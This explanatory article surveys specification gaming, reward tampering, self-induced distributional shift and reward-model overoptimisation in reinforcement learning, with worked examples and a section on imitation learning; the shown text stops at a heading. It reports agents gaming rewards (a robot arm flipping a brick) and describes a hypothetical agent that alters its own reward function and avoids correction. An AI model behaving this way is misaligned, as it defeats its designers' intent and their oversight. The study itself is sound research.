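# Specification gaming and self-induced distributional shift in reinforcement learning and robotics

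## Background: how an agent's behaviour becomes its training data

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward, a number its designer assigns to outcomes. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Unlike most other machine learning programs, the agent produces its own training examples by acting. A program that learns to label photographs, for example, usually trains on a collection assembled beforehand. Once training changes how the agent acts, the agent produces different examples.

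Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it later receives. When the agent's own behaviour causes the shift, a mistake in the objective that hardly mattered at the start of training can become the main influence on the result, even if the objective stays the same.

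### The loop, and the average it maximises

In reinforcement learning, the designer specifies which outcomes are good. As Ding (2026) explains in the Princeton dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, the reward function encodes the desired outcome, and the learning process has to find the behaviour that produces it. At each time step the environment is in some state, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the positions of the objects on its table. The agent observes the state and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the reward function returns a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one recorded run of a policy in its environment.

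The return of a rollout is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the discount slightly favours quick solutions.

During training, the algorithm runs the policy to collect rollouts, makes the actions that led to high returns more likely, and repeats the process with the adjusted policy. Murphy writes the probability of a rollout as the probability of the initial state multiplied, for every step, by the probability that the policy picks the action and the probabilities of the next state and the reward that follow. Training changes only the policy's factors, but this is enough to change which rollouts are common.

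On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy has just produced. Off-policy algorithms can also reuse rollouts from earlier policies or from human demonstrators. With reuse, the training data changes more slowly as the policy changes, but the policy still affects the data as long as it keeps adding rollouts. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm with an off-policy method and still observed that the quality of the policy "directly feeds back into the data acquisition process".

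The objective can also be written without any mention of time. For this one needs the state distribution of a policy, also known as its occupancy: how often each situation occurs when that policy runs. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the version for pairs of states and actions as the relative frequency of visits, discounted by how far each visit lies in the future. In the notation of Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, the occupancy of state s and action a is

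η(s, a) = Σ over t of γ^t · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t)

and the expected return of the policy is

J = Σ over all s and a of η(s, a) · R(s, a).

The weights η sum to 1/(1 − γ), so the expected return is a weighted average of rewards multiplied by that constant. The reward table R is fixed, so the policy affects the expected return only through the weights.

In a toy example, a cleaning robot moves between two rooms and earns a point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin. It bins one piece per step in room A and two in room B. Its first policy leaves room A with probability 0.05 at each step and leaves room B with probability 0.45. Over a long run, it spends 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, of its steps in room B, and its average reward without discounting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 per step. Training then shifts the policy towards room B, where the reward is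 higher. If the two probabilities end up swapped, the robot spends 90% of its steps in room B and averages 1.9. The reward per step in each room hasn't changed, but room B now supplies 900 of every thousand recorded steps instead of 100, and the next round of training learns from those records.

Popov and colleagues changed which states a learner visited while keeping the reward fixed. Their simulated arm had to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another, for a reward of 1 on success and 0 otherwise. When every attempt began with both bricks on the table, the arm made no progress, because random movement almost never produces a stacked brick. When attempts began at points along the successful runs of an already trained controller, every training run learned the task within a million steps. The parallel with the two rooms is only partial, because there the policy changed the distribution,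 whereas here the experimenters changed it and also shortened the attempts. The experiment does show how much learning can depend on which states the learner sees.

### Proxy and true reward

Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so Karwowski and colleagues suggest treating the reward function as a proxy for the true objective. Training maximises this measurable proxy reward in place of the true reward, which is what the designer wants.

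Suppose the bin in room B has a hole, and the robot scores its two points per step by repeatedly dropping the same two cans through it. The proxy reward counts pieces landing in a bin, but the true reward, the amount of litter cleared away, is zero in that room.

| | First policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps in room A | 90% | 10% |
| Share of steps in room B | 10% | 90% |
| Average proxy reward per step | 1.1 | 1.9 |
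| Average true reward per step | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The proxy overrates room B by two points under either policy. This error adds 0.2 to the average under the first policy and 1.8 under the second. A designer who checked the proxy against the first policy's records would have found it correct in nine out of ten steps.

The same gap can open outside toy examples. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, drew pairs of reward functions at random, and blended each pair to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. They then optimised each proxy harder and harder. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. That figure depends on how they sampled environments and rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often a robotics team should expect the same, but it is evidence that the pattern is more than a collection of odd anecdotes.

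The Lego arm produced one of the best-known cases of specification gaming. The arm learned nothing from the plain stacking reward when it began in the ordinary starting position, so Popov and colleagues added partial rewards. The arm then received 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for grasping it, and 1 for completing the stack. A grasp counted once the brick was at least 3 cm above the table. In one version, they computed the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over.

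Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain in *Specification gaming* why flipping the brick was rewarded. The reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face, and turning the brick upside down raises that face without lifting the brick onto anything. To rule this out, the designers would also have had to specify that the top face must be above the bottom face and that the bottom face must line up with the top of the other brick. Designers can easily forget one such condition. Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, and add that a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would have missed.

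Popov and colleagues found other similar failures. One policy gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. Another held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived.

### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

In all of these cases the reward function worked as written. The computer correctly measured the height of the bottom face, but that height was the wrong thing to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) calls this reward gaming and distinguishes it from reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. An agent could tamper with the reward function's code, the observations it receives, the human feedback used to train it, or the memory location that holds the final number.

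A bug in Super Mario World lets players run arbitrary code through particular sequences of moves, so an agent could in theory use it to give itself a higher score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that is supposed to learn from its user whether to gather rocks or diamonds, but gets more reward by altering its own reward function and avoiding correction.

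Distinguishing gaming from tampering helps in choosing a repair. Leike and colleagues point out that a more accurate reward helps against gaming, whereas tampering calls for protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback. Papers differ, however, on how the two terms relate. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from tampering by definition, while Krakovna and colleagues list tampering among the challenges of solving specification gaming. The two are also harder to tell apart when people are part of the reward process. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system that can earn high reward by satisfying its users, either by giving them good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

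### External and self-induced shift

A crash predictor trained on summer driving meets its first snow. The roads would have been white whether or not anyone had built the predictor, so the shift is external. Now take a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. If it works, drivers brake, and the crashes it predicts do not happen. Its later data contain fewer crashes because of its own warnings. Both examples come from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, who introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for the self-induced kind, together with experiments on when learners exploit it. The test is whether the change would have occurred had the learner not been there. (Overfitting is a separate matter, since a model can overfit while the source of its data stays exactly as it was.)

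Self-induced shift is sometimes desirable. The collision alarm changes its data by preventing crashes, which is its purpose. In reinforcement learning, designers usually encourage such shifts. For example, a robot learning to walk should stop visiting states in which it is lying on the floor. Krueger and colleagues consider a shift a problem when it raises the score in a way the designer would reject. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

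*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) connected such loops to reward hacking, the usual name for specification gaming when the objective is a reward, before the term "self-induced distributional shift" was in use. The paper classed reward hacking as a problem of wrong objectives, and distributional shift as a problem of poor training data when the objective is right. But its list of sources of reward hacking includes feedback loops. Its example is an advertising system that displays popular ads in larger type. The larger type makes an ad more prominent and so brings it more clicks, which the system treats as a sign of popularity. An ad with a brief burst of luck can therefore end up permanently on top, and the click count, which was supposed to identify the most useful ads, mostly records the system's own earlier choices.

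The passage describes a mechanism and reports no experiment. Amodei and colleagues thought that engineers could catch an obviously broken loop of this kind in testing, with some lost revenue, but expected worse problems from more complicated rewards and from agents that act over longer periods. Whether designers look for the loop depends on how they model the problem. Murphy uses online advertising to illustrate the contextual bandit, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the agent's actions don't influence the situations that come next. This simplification is sensible for many purposes, but it rules out the loop by assumption.

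### Three ways to "alter the objective"

People who describe these loops often say that training "alters the objective". The phrase covers three different events.

The formula can stay the same while the weight of each situation changes. In the two rooms, for example, the robot's route changed, but the points per piece of litter, the bins and the hole did not.

Someone may also retrain the evaluator, the part of the system that turns behaviour into a training signal. Leike and colleagues propose fitting a network, called the reward model, to a user's feedback while the agent trains against it. A behaviour that once received a high reward may then receive a low one. This is usually the purpose of retraining, because the user cannot correct the loopholes the agent discovers if the reward model is frozen. But the user is now judging what the current policy does, so the policy influences which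 examples its own evaluator learns from.

The environment, including the people in it, can also change in response to the agent. Drivers come to rely on the alarm, and readers' tastes move towards what the recommender shows them, so the same action in what looks like the same situation has different consequences than before. The formula can stay the same here too. The advertising system counted clicks throughout, but what it displayed changed what people clicked on.

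The reward or the environment itself changes only when the evaluator is retrained or the environment responds to the agent. A change of weights, meaning a change in how often the policy visits each state, alters neither, however different the resulting behaviour looks. Whether a case counts as a change of weights or a response from the environment depends on what the modeller includes in the state. If the state includes every driver's habits, then a driver who has grown careless is in a different state, which the policy now visits more often. Designers rarely have a record of such habits, so the driver will look the same as before in their data.

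## How this differs from overfitting to a fixed dataset

A model overfits when it does well on its training sample and worse on fresh data from the same source. For example, a reward model that learns from 200 rated rollouts might associate bright light with success because the good rollouts all happened to take place in it. More rollouts from the same source would remove that coincidence. The problem is different when an agent changes its own data, because an evaluator can be accurate on fresh data from the original source and still be wrong about what the agent does now.

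### Three parts of an evaluator's error

Suppose engineers fit a reward model to labelled rollouts from a starting policy and then train a new policy against it. Let E_train be the reward model's average error on the rollouts it learned from, E_old its average error on fresh rollouts from the starting policy, and E_new its average error on rollouts from the new policy. Then

E_new = E_train + (E_old − E_train) + (E_new − E_old).

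The sampling gap is E_old − E_train, where E_train is the training error. A large sampling gap is what people usually mean by overfitting. The shift gap is E_new − E_old, and it arises because the same reward model now scores different behaviour. The shift gap can be negative if the new policy spends its time in situations that the reward model happens to score accurately.

More labelled rollouts from the starting policy shrink the sampling gap, since a coincidence that holds in 200 rollouts rarely holds in 200,000, but they may not shrink the shift gap. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show this for language models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They study a procedure in which people compare pairs of answers from a starting model, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language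 model towards answers with high predicted scores. They assume that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human judgement exactly, so the best available setting is a compromise that favours accuracy on the most common kinds of training answers. Even with unlimited data from the starting model, training finds the best compromise for that model's answers, which is generally not the best one for the answers the model gives after reinforcement learning.

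Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the argument with a small experiment in which an action is a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface above it. Their reward model was a network with only four hidden units, far too few to fit all the bumps. It ranked pairs of actions accurately near the starting policy. As the policy moved away, its rankings became less accurate, and the true reward rose for a while and then fell.

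### What a KL penalty does to a rare exploit

Designers often try to limit the shift by charging the policy for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a starting policy π₀ and a new policy π, it is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ over outcomes x of π(x) · log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Training with a KL penalty maximises

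J(π) = Σ π(x) · r(x) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where r is the proxy reward and β is the price of moving. The policy that maximises J has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

Each outcome's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by a constant Z. Z is the sum of these products over all outcomes, so the new probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives the result with β included in the reward, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof with β shown explicitly.

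To see why it holds, take logarithms of the formula and rearrange it to r(x) = β · log(π*(x)/π₀(x)) + β · log Z. Substituting this for r in J makes the π₀ terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is never negative. J is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*.

The formula can greatly increase the probability of rare outcomes with high scores. For example, suppose a robot succeeds at its task in 10% of attempts, earning a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. In one attempt in 10,000, it finds an exploit that earns a proxy reward of 1.5 and a true reward of 0. All other attempts fail and earn 0 on both measures. At β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the probability of success by e^10, about 22,000, the probability of the exploit by e^15, about 3.3 million, and the probability of failure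 by 1. The products are roughly 2,203 for success, 327 for the exploit and 0.9 for failure. Dividing each by their total gives the column for β = 0.1 below.

| | Starting policy | β = 0.25 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 85.3% | 87.0% | 4.3% |
| Exploit | 0.01% | 0.6% | 12.9% | 95.7% |
| Failure | 89.99% | 14.1% | 0.04% | almost 0% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.10 | 0.86 | 1.06 | 1.48 |
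| Average true reward | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

As the penalty weakens, successes first replace failures, and the true success rate peaks at about 96% near β = 0.15. Exploits then replace successes and outnumber them once β drops below about 0.072. The average proxy reward rises throughout, so a designer who monitors only that number sees steady improvement. The evaluator's score for each outcome stays the same, and only the frequencies of the outcomes change.

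Suppose the designer had labelled 1,000 fresh attempts by the starting policy before training. The probability that none of them contains the exploit is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.90. If the evaluator's own training sample contained no exploit, its training error is zero. Its average error on the starting policy is 0.0001 × 1.5 = 0.00015, so the sampling gap is 0.00015. At β = 0.05, the shift gap is about 1.43.

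The formula describes an ideal end point, and a real training run may stop well short of it. An algorithm that learns from its own rollouts must find the exploit before it can repeat it. The formula also assumes the policy can choose any mix of outcomes, but a robot chooses only its actions and has no control over whether a wet can slips from its gripper.

How much protection a KL penalty gives depends on the kind of error in the reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall of true reward in language models. They point out that simple noise could not have caused the fall. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then choosing outcomes with a higher proxy selects partly for noise but still raises the expected true reward. In the robot example, by contrast, the proxy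 is wrong about only one outcome, which is worthless.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when very large errors are extremely rare (a light-tailed distribution), loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. When they are more common (a heavy-tailed distribution), some policies collect arbitrarily high proxy reward while doing no better than the starting policy. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring, but the favourable result concerns a true reward that can grow without limit. In the robot example, the true reward cannot exceed 1 and the error never exceeds 1.5, yet the true success rate still collapses.

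More labels allow a policy to move further, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model each possible response as having its own true reward, drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M pairwise comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

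σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further movement cannot raise this ceiling. Each extra unit of useful divergence therefore requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons. Doubling the ceiling means quadrupling the logarithm, which would turn a thousand comparisons into roughly a trillion.

This model assumes that a comparison carries no information about responses that nobody compared, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues still found the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of human judges. The curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

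### Errors already in the data, and situations the data never held

The exponential formula multiplies starting probabilities, so anything that starts at zero stays at zero. The formula can describe a policy that does more of something the starting policy occasionally did, such as the exploit in one attempt in 10,000, but it can't describe a policy reaching a situation the starting policy could never produce.

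When the old data already contains the relevant situations, engineers can correct for the shift without collecting new labels. They refit the evaluator using importance weighting, which weights each old example by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Ackermann and colleagues refitted their reward models this way between rounds of training. On a summarisation task with a small language model, 74% of summaries beat a reference summary after three rounds, compared with 63% under standard training, according to a larger reward model used as the judge.

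Reweighting may account for only part of the improvement. Importance weights vary widely, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them, in part by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a separate single run, changing the penalty alone raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method with two rounds reached 68.6%. Their experiment with actions on a plane is cleaner evidence for reweighting because it used unflattened weights, and the policy came close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

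Reweighting the training data cannot help with situations that the data doesn't contain. A car trained to imitate human drivers can drift, through small errors, into positions that never appear in the drivers' recordings. The Lego arm's early rollouts likewise contained almost no data on stacked bricks. Someone has to obtain labels or demonstrations for these new situations.

The line between the two kinds of shift depends on the amount of data. A modern language model gives every possible text a positive probability, so reweighting always applies in principle, but a text with a probability of one in a trillion will not appear in any dataset that people can label. Even the robot's exploit, which the starting policy does produce, would be missing from most samples of 1,000 attempts.

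### Reusing one test set

Several other problems resemble self-induced shift but have different remedies. One arises when researchers reuse a test set for years. Each team adjusts its designs after seeing earlier scores, so the designs can come to fit the particular test examples even if nobody trains on them. As in an agent's loop, later choices depend on earlier feedback, but a better image classifier doesn't change which photographs are in the test set. The test score may instead overstate performance on fresh data from the same source.

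Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used collections of labelled images. They followed the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divided the drop into an adaptivity gap from fitting the old test set, a distribution gap from differences between the old and new sources, and a generalisation gap from chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 new ImageNet pictures, chance could account for only about one point.

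Classifiers with higher scores on the old test lost less accuracy on the new one. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest classifiers should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most time to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to slightly harder images, a small external shift that they had tried to avoid. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study that avoided this shift by using about a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, whose organisers had kept back extra test data from exactly the same source. The study found little sign of overfitting.

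Even deliberately tuning on the test set does limited damage. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models to compare choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) on the test set with choosing them on separate validation data, as textbooks recommend. Tuning on the test set inflated the scores, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it hardly changed the ranking of the models. On CIFAR-10, it gained nothing in 48% of runs, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) likewise found no harmful fitting to the validation data in about 60% of searches.

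*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers an explanation. Models built for the same task tend to make the same predictions, so trying many of them gives fewer chances to overfit the test set than the number of attempts suggests. These results give little reason for confidence about reward models, though. Fregonara and colleagues usually picked the best of 30 configurations, whereas reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts a whole network to raise the score, and generates new behaviour as it does so.

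### Memorising a fixed set of game levels

An agent that produces its own rollouts can also overfit in the ordinary sense. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and earns a reward for getting past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. A program generates the levels, so the experimenters could choose how many to train an agent on and then test it on new levels from the same generator.

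Agents trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. Agents trained on 16,000 levels solved 89% of their training levels and 88% of new ones. Their training score was lower because a small network could no longer memorise all the levels; a larger network solved 98% of both the training levels and the new ones. The policy influenced which parts of each level it saw, so it affected its own training data, but the set of levels stayed fixed and the reward was correct everywhere. The error was in the policy, which had learned facts about particular levels, and training on more levels from the same source fixed it.

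### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Training on more levels from the same source does not help if every level contains the same coincidence. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

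Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent outside its training conditions remains competent but pursues a goal other than the one its reward was meant to encourage. They tested which wrong goal the agent had learned by making the wall at the end of the level passable. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. The part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall, so it had learned to substitute the wall for the coin, rather than moving right.

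In both goal misgeneralisation and specification gaming, the agent competently does the wrong thing, so the two are easy to confuse. But an agent that games its specification scores well on the stated reward, while the CoinRun agent scores badly once the coin has moved. The shift in CoinRun was also external, because the experimenters moved the coin. The remedy was to vary the training levels rather than add more of the same kind. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of them greatly reduced the failure.

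### Three tests

The simplest way to check for overfitting is to test a model on new data from the same source as its training data. If a reward model's error is much higher on new rollouts from the starting policy than on the rollouts it learned from, it has overfitted. A good result on this test is weak evidence of what will happen after further training, as the robot example with 1,000 labelled attempts shows.

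To look for a shift gap, engineers have to label fresh rollouts from the current policy (on-policy data). In the robot example at β = 0.1, about 13% of attempts are exploits, so 20 labelled attempts have a 94% chance of including at least one. *D2PO* (2024), which proposes a method for updating reward models during language model training, reports such a check on reward models that were not updated. Their accuracy on pairs of answers from the current policy generally fell as training went on, at some points to about 50%, which is chance level. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that overoptimisation, in which further training on the proxy lowers the true reward, is hard to detect without labels from the regions the policy is exploring.

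Both checks compare the evaluator with labels, and the labels can be wrong. In the cleaning robot's room B, a reward model could learn to predict the number of pieces landing in the bin perfectly, on both old and new rollouts, while the same two cans kept falling through the hole. Detecting this requires an independent measure, such as weighing the litter left on the floor.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a small language model on mathematics problems using a reward model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct without access to the official solution. They compared 25,600 of these estimates, made during training on the language model's own answers (on-policy data), with an answer key that was not used in the reward. The average mismatch between estimated probability and actual accuracy was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional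 judge built on the same underlying model, and they saw no sign of reward hacking.

However, on problems that the language model mostly failed before training, the reward model gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17% were. The favourable result also comes from a company's researchers, who tested their own product over only 100 training steps. Still, few other checks directly test whether a reward remains accurate as the policy changes.

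| Problem | Fresh data from the old source | Fresh on-policy data | Independent check of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a sample | Error rises | Error is usually high too | Labels are right |
| Shift that exposes an evaluator's mistakes | Error stays low | Error rises | Labels are right |
| Labels that measure the wrong thing | Error stays low | Error stays low | Labels are wrong |
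| Goal misgeneralisation | Error stays low | Error stays low until the surroundings change | Labels are right |

The CoinRun agent would pass all three tests as long as the coin stayed at the end of the level. Finding its mistake requires a fourth test, in which someone deliberately changes the environment and runs the agent again.

Real systems often have more than one of these problems. A reward model trained on few labels may overfit to them and also fail on the new policy's behaviour. More labels from the old source can help with both, because they include more of the rare cases that the new policy will make common. Gao and colleagues found less overoptimisation with larger sets of comparisons.

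Researchers also often describe overoptimisation as "overfitting to the reward model". Fregonara and colleagues define overfitting broadly, as an inflated estimate of how well a model will generalise, and the phrase is defensible in that sense. It is misleading when it suggests that the remedies for a small sample will be enough.

In principle, enough data would remove the shift gap. If the labels were correct and covered every situation that any policy could reach, and the evaluator were flexible enough to fit them all, a new policy would have no evaluator errors to exploit. Leike and colleagues list a similar remedy, widening the training data until it includes all relevant cases. Covering even one rare case can require many labels. For the exploit that occurs in one attempt in 10,000, a designer would need about 30,000 labelled attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and would have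 to collect them without knowing that the exploit existed.

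## Driving by imitation: a car that keeps braking

A car can learn to drive without any reward. Engineers record a human driver, usually called the expert, and train a policy to predict the expert's action from the sensor readings at that moment. This method, called behaviour cloning, is ordinary supervised learning. It picks the policy with the lowest average disagreement with the expert over the recorded states. Engineers then usually check the policy's held-out error, which is its average disagreement with the expert on recordings they kept out of training.

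A cloned policy has no reward to game, but once it drives, its actions determine what it sees next. It can therefore fail on the road even if it does well on every recording.

### How the brake latches

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car that learns when to brake for a yellow light. Suppose the car's policy receives both the camera image and its own last action as inputs. People hold a pedal down for seconds at a time, so if the policy chooses an action ten times a second, the last action predicts the next one almost perfectly. A policy that copied its last action and ignored the road would match the driver except at the few moments when the driver changes pedals.

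On the road, the car brakes once by mistake. At the next step, its last action is "brake". In the recordings, braking was nearly always followed by more braking, so the car brakes again. The recordings contain few moments when the brake is on and the road is clear, so the policy has had little chance to learn to release the brake.

Held-out error does not reveal the problem, because the last action in every recording is the driver's own. For a toy version, take a driver who holds the accelerator down for 100 steps on an empty road, and a policy that repeats its last action with probability 0.99 and switches pedals with probability 0.01. On the driver's recording, the policy is wrong in 1% of steps, which suggests one mistake per 100 steps. When it drives by itself, a slip lasts until another slip undoes it. The car is braking at step t if the number of slips so far is odd, and the probability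 of that is (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t)/2, where ε = 0.01. Summed over T steps, the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2,

or about 28.7 for T = 100. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this formula, which comes from earlier work by Kääriäinen on predicting sequences.

Both tests use the same policy and the same standard for judging it, and only the state distribution differs. Steps where the last action was braking never occur in the driver's recording, but they make up more than a quarter of the steps when the policy drives. This is the shift gap from the previous section, and here it occurs without any training against a reward.

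### How much the errors can compound

Ross and colleagues prove limits on the damage. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of policy π over T steps, with π* standing for the expert. If the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged over the states the *expert* visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε.

The probability of making at least one mistake in T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be in a state nobody demonstrated, and it may then incur the full cost at each of up to T steps. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of T, so no better bound holds in general.

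If the policy instead disagrees with probability ε on the states it visits *itself*, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the cost simply counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1.

For T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost is at most 100 in the former case and, with u = 1, at most 1 in the latter. A 100-step run can't cost more than 100 anyway, so low error on the expert's states doesn't limit the extra cost any further here.

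The comparison makes the linear bound look a little better than it is, because an error of 0.01 is much harder to reach on the policy's own states than on the driver's. The toy policy has an error of 0.01 on the driver's states and 0.287 on its own. With an error of 0.287, the linear bound is 28.7, exactly the number of mistakes the policy makes. Spencer and colleagues restate the T²ε theorem with the error measured on the learner's states, which removes the distinction between these two errors. The linear bound also depends on the expert being able to recover from mistakes. If one wrong turn sends the car off a cliff, u can be as large as T, which brings the bound back to 100.

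### DAgger, and what it asks of the human

A policy can learn to do well on its own states only if someone says what the right action there would have been. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects these labels in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and engineers train a policy on the recordings.
2. The policy drives, and the engineers record the states it reaches. Optionally, the expert's action replaces the policy's at a random share of steps, which shrinks from round to round.
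3. The expert gives the action she would have taken in each of these states.
4. The engineers add the new pairs to all the earlier data and train the next policy on everything.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep whichever policy does best on validation.

In the toy example, the policy's first drive would produce many states with the brake on and the road empty. The expert would label each of them "accelerate", so copying the last action would no longer keep training error low. DAgger changes the mix of states in the training data, while the expert's standard for labeling them stays the same.

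After a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the policies has an error on the states it visits that is only slightly above ε_N, the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds combined. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, but the losses used to train neural networks generally are not. ε_N may also be large if no available policy can match the expert in all those states.

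Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human supplied the correct steering for each image. With plain cloning, adding demonstration laps did not improve the driving, because the laps were nearly alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, the kart no longer fell off.

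A failure similar to the latched brake occurred in Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed Mario standing right against one, and the cloned policy got stuck there. DAgger's policies also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labeled those situations with the actions it would take, and later policies learned from the labels how to get free. Those later policies covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of roughly 4,200 to 4,300.

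Unlike a planning program, a person giving corrections gets tired. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) lists the drawbacks of DAgger: the corrections are tedious to give, a half-trained robot may reach dangerous states, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computation. Steering a car that doesn't respond is also unnatural, because the person has to choose the right action quickly at each moment without feeling its effect.

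Laskey and colleagues' method, DART, instead disturbs the demonstrations themselves. While the human operates the robot, software adds random noise to the commands, so the robot drifts a little and the human brings it back. The recordings then include recoveries, and the robot's own policy never has to run during data collection. Because the size of the noise matters, DART trains a preliminary policy, measures how its actions differ from the human's, and shapes the noise to resemble those differences.

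They tested this on a Toyota robot that had to push groceries aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Each of four people gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each method. The robot cleared a path to the bottle in 79% of trials with the noise and 49% with plain cloning. Doubling the noise setting lowered the figure to 72%, perhaps because it made the human's job too hard. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the demonstrator.

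### Mistaken causes or missing situations?

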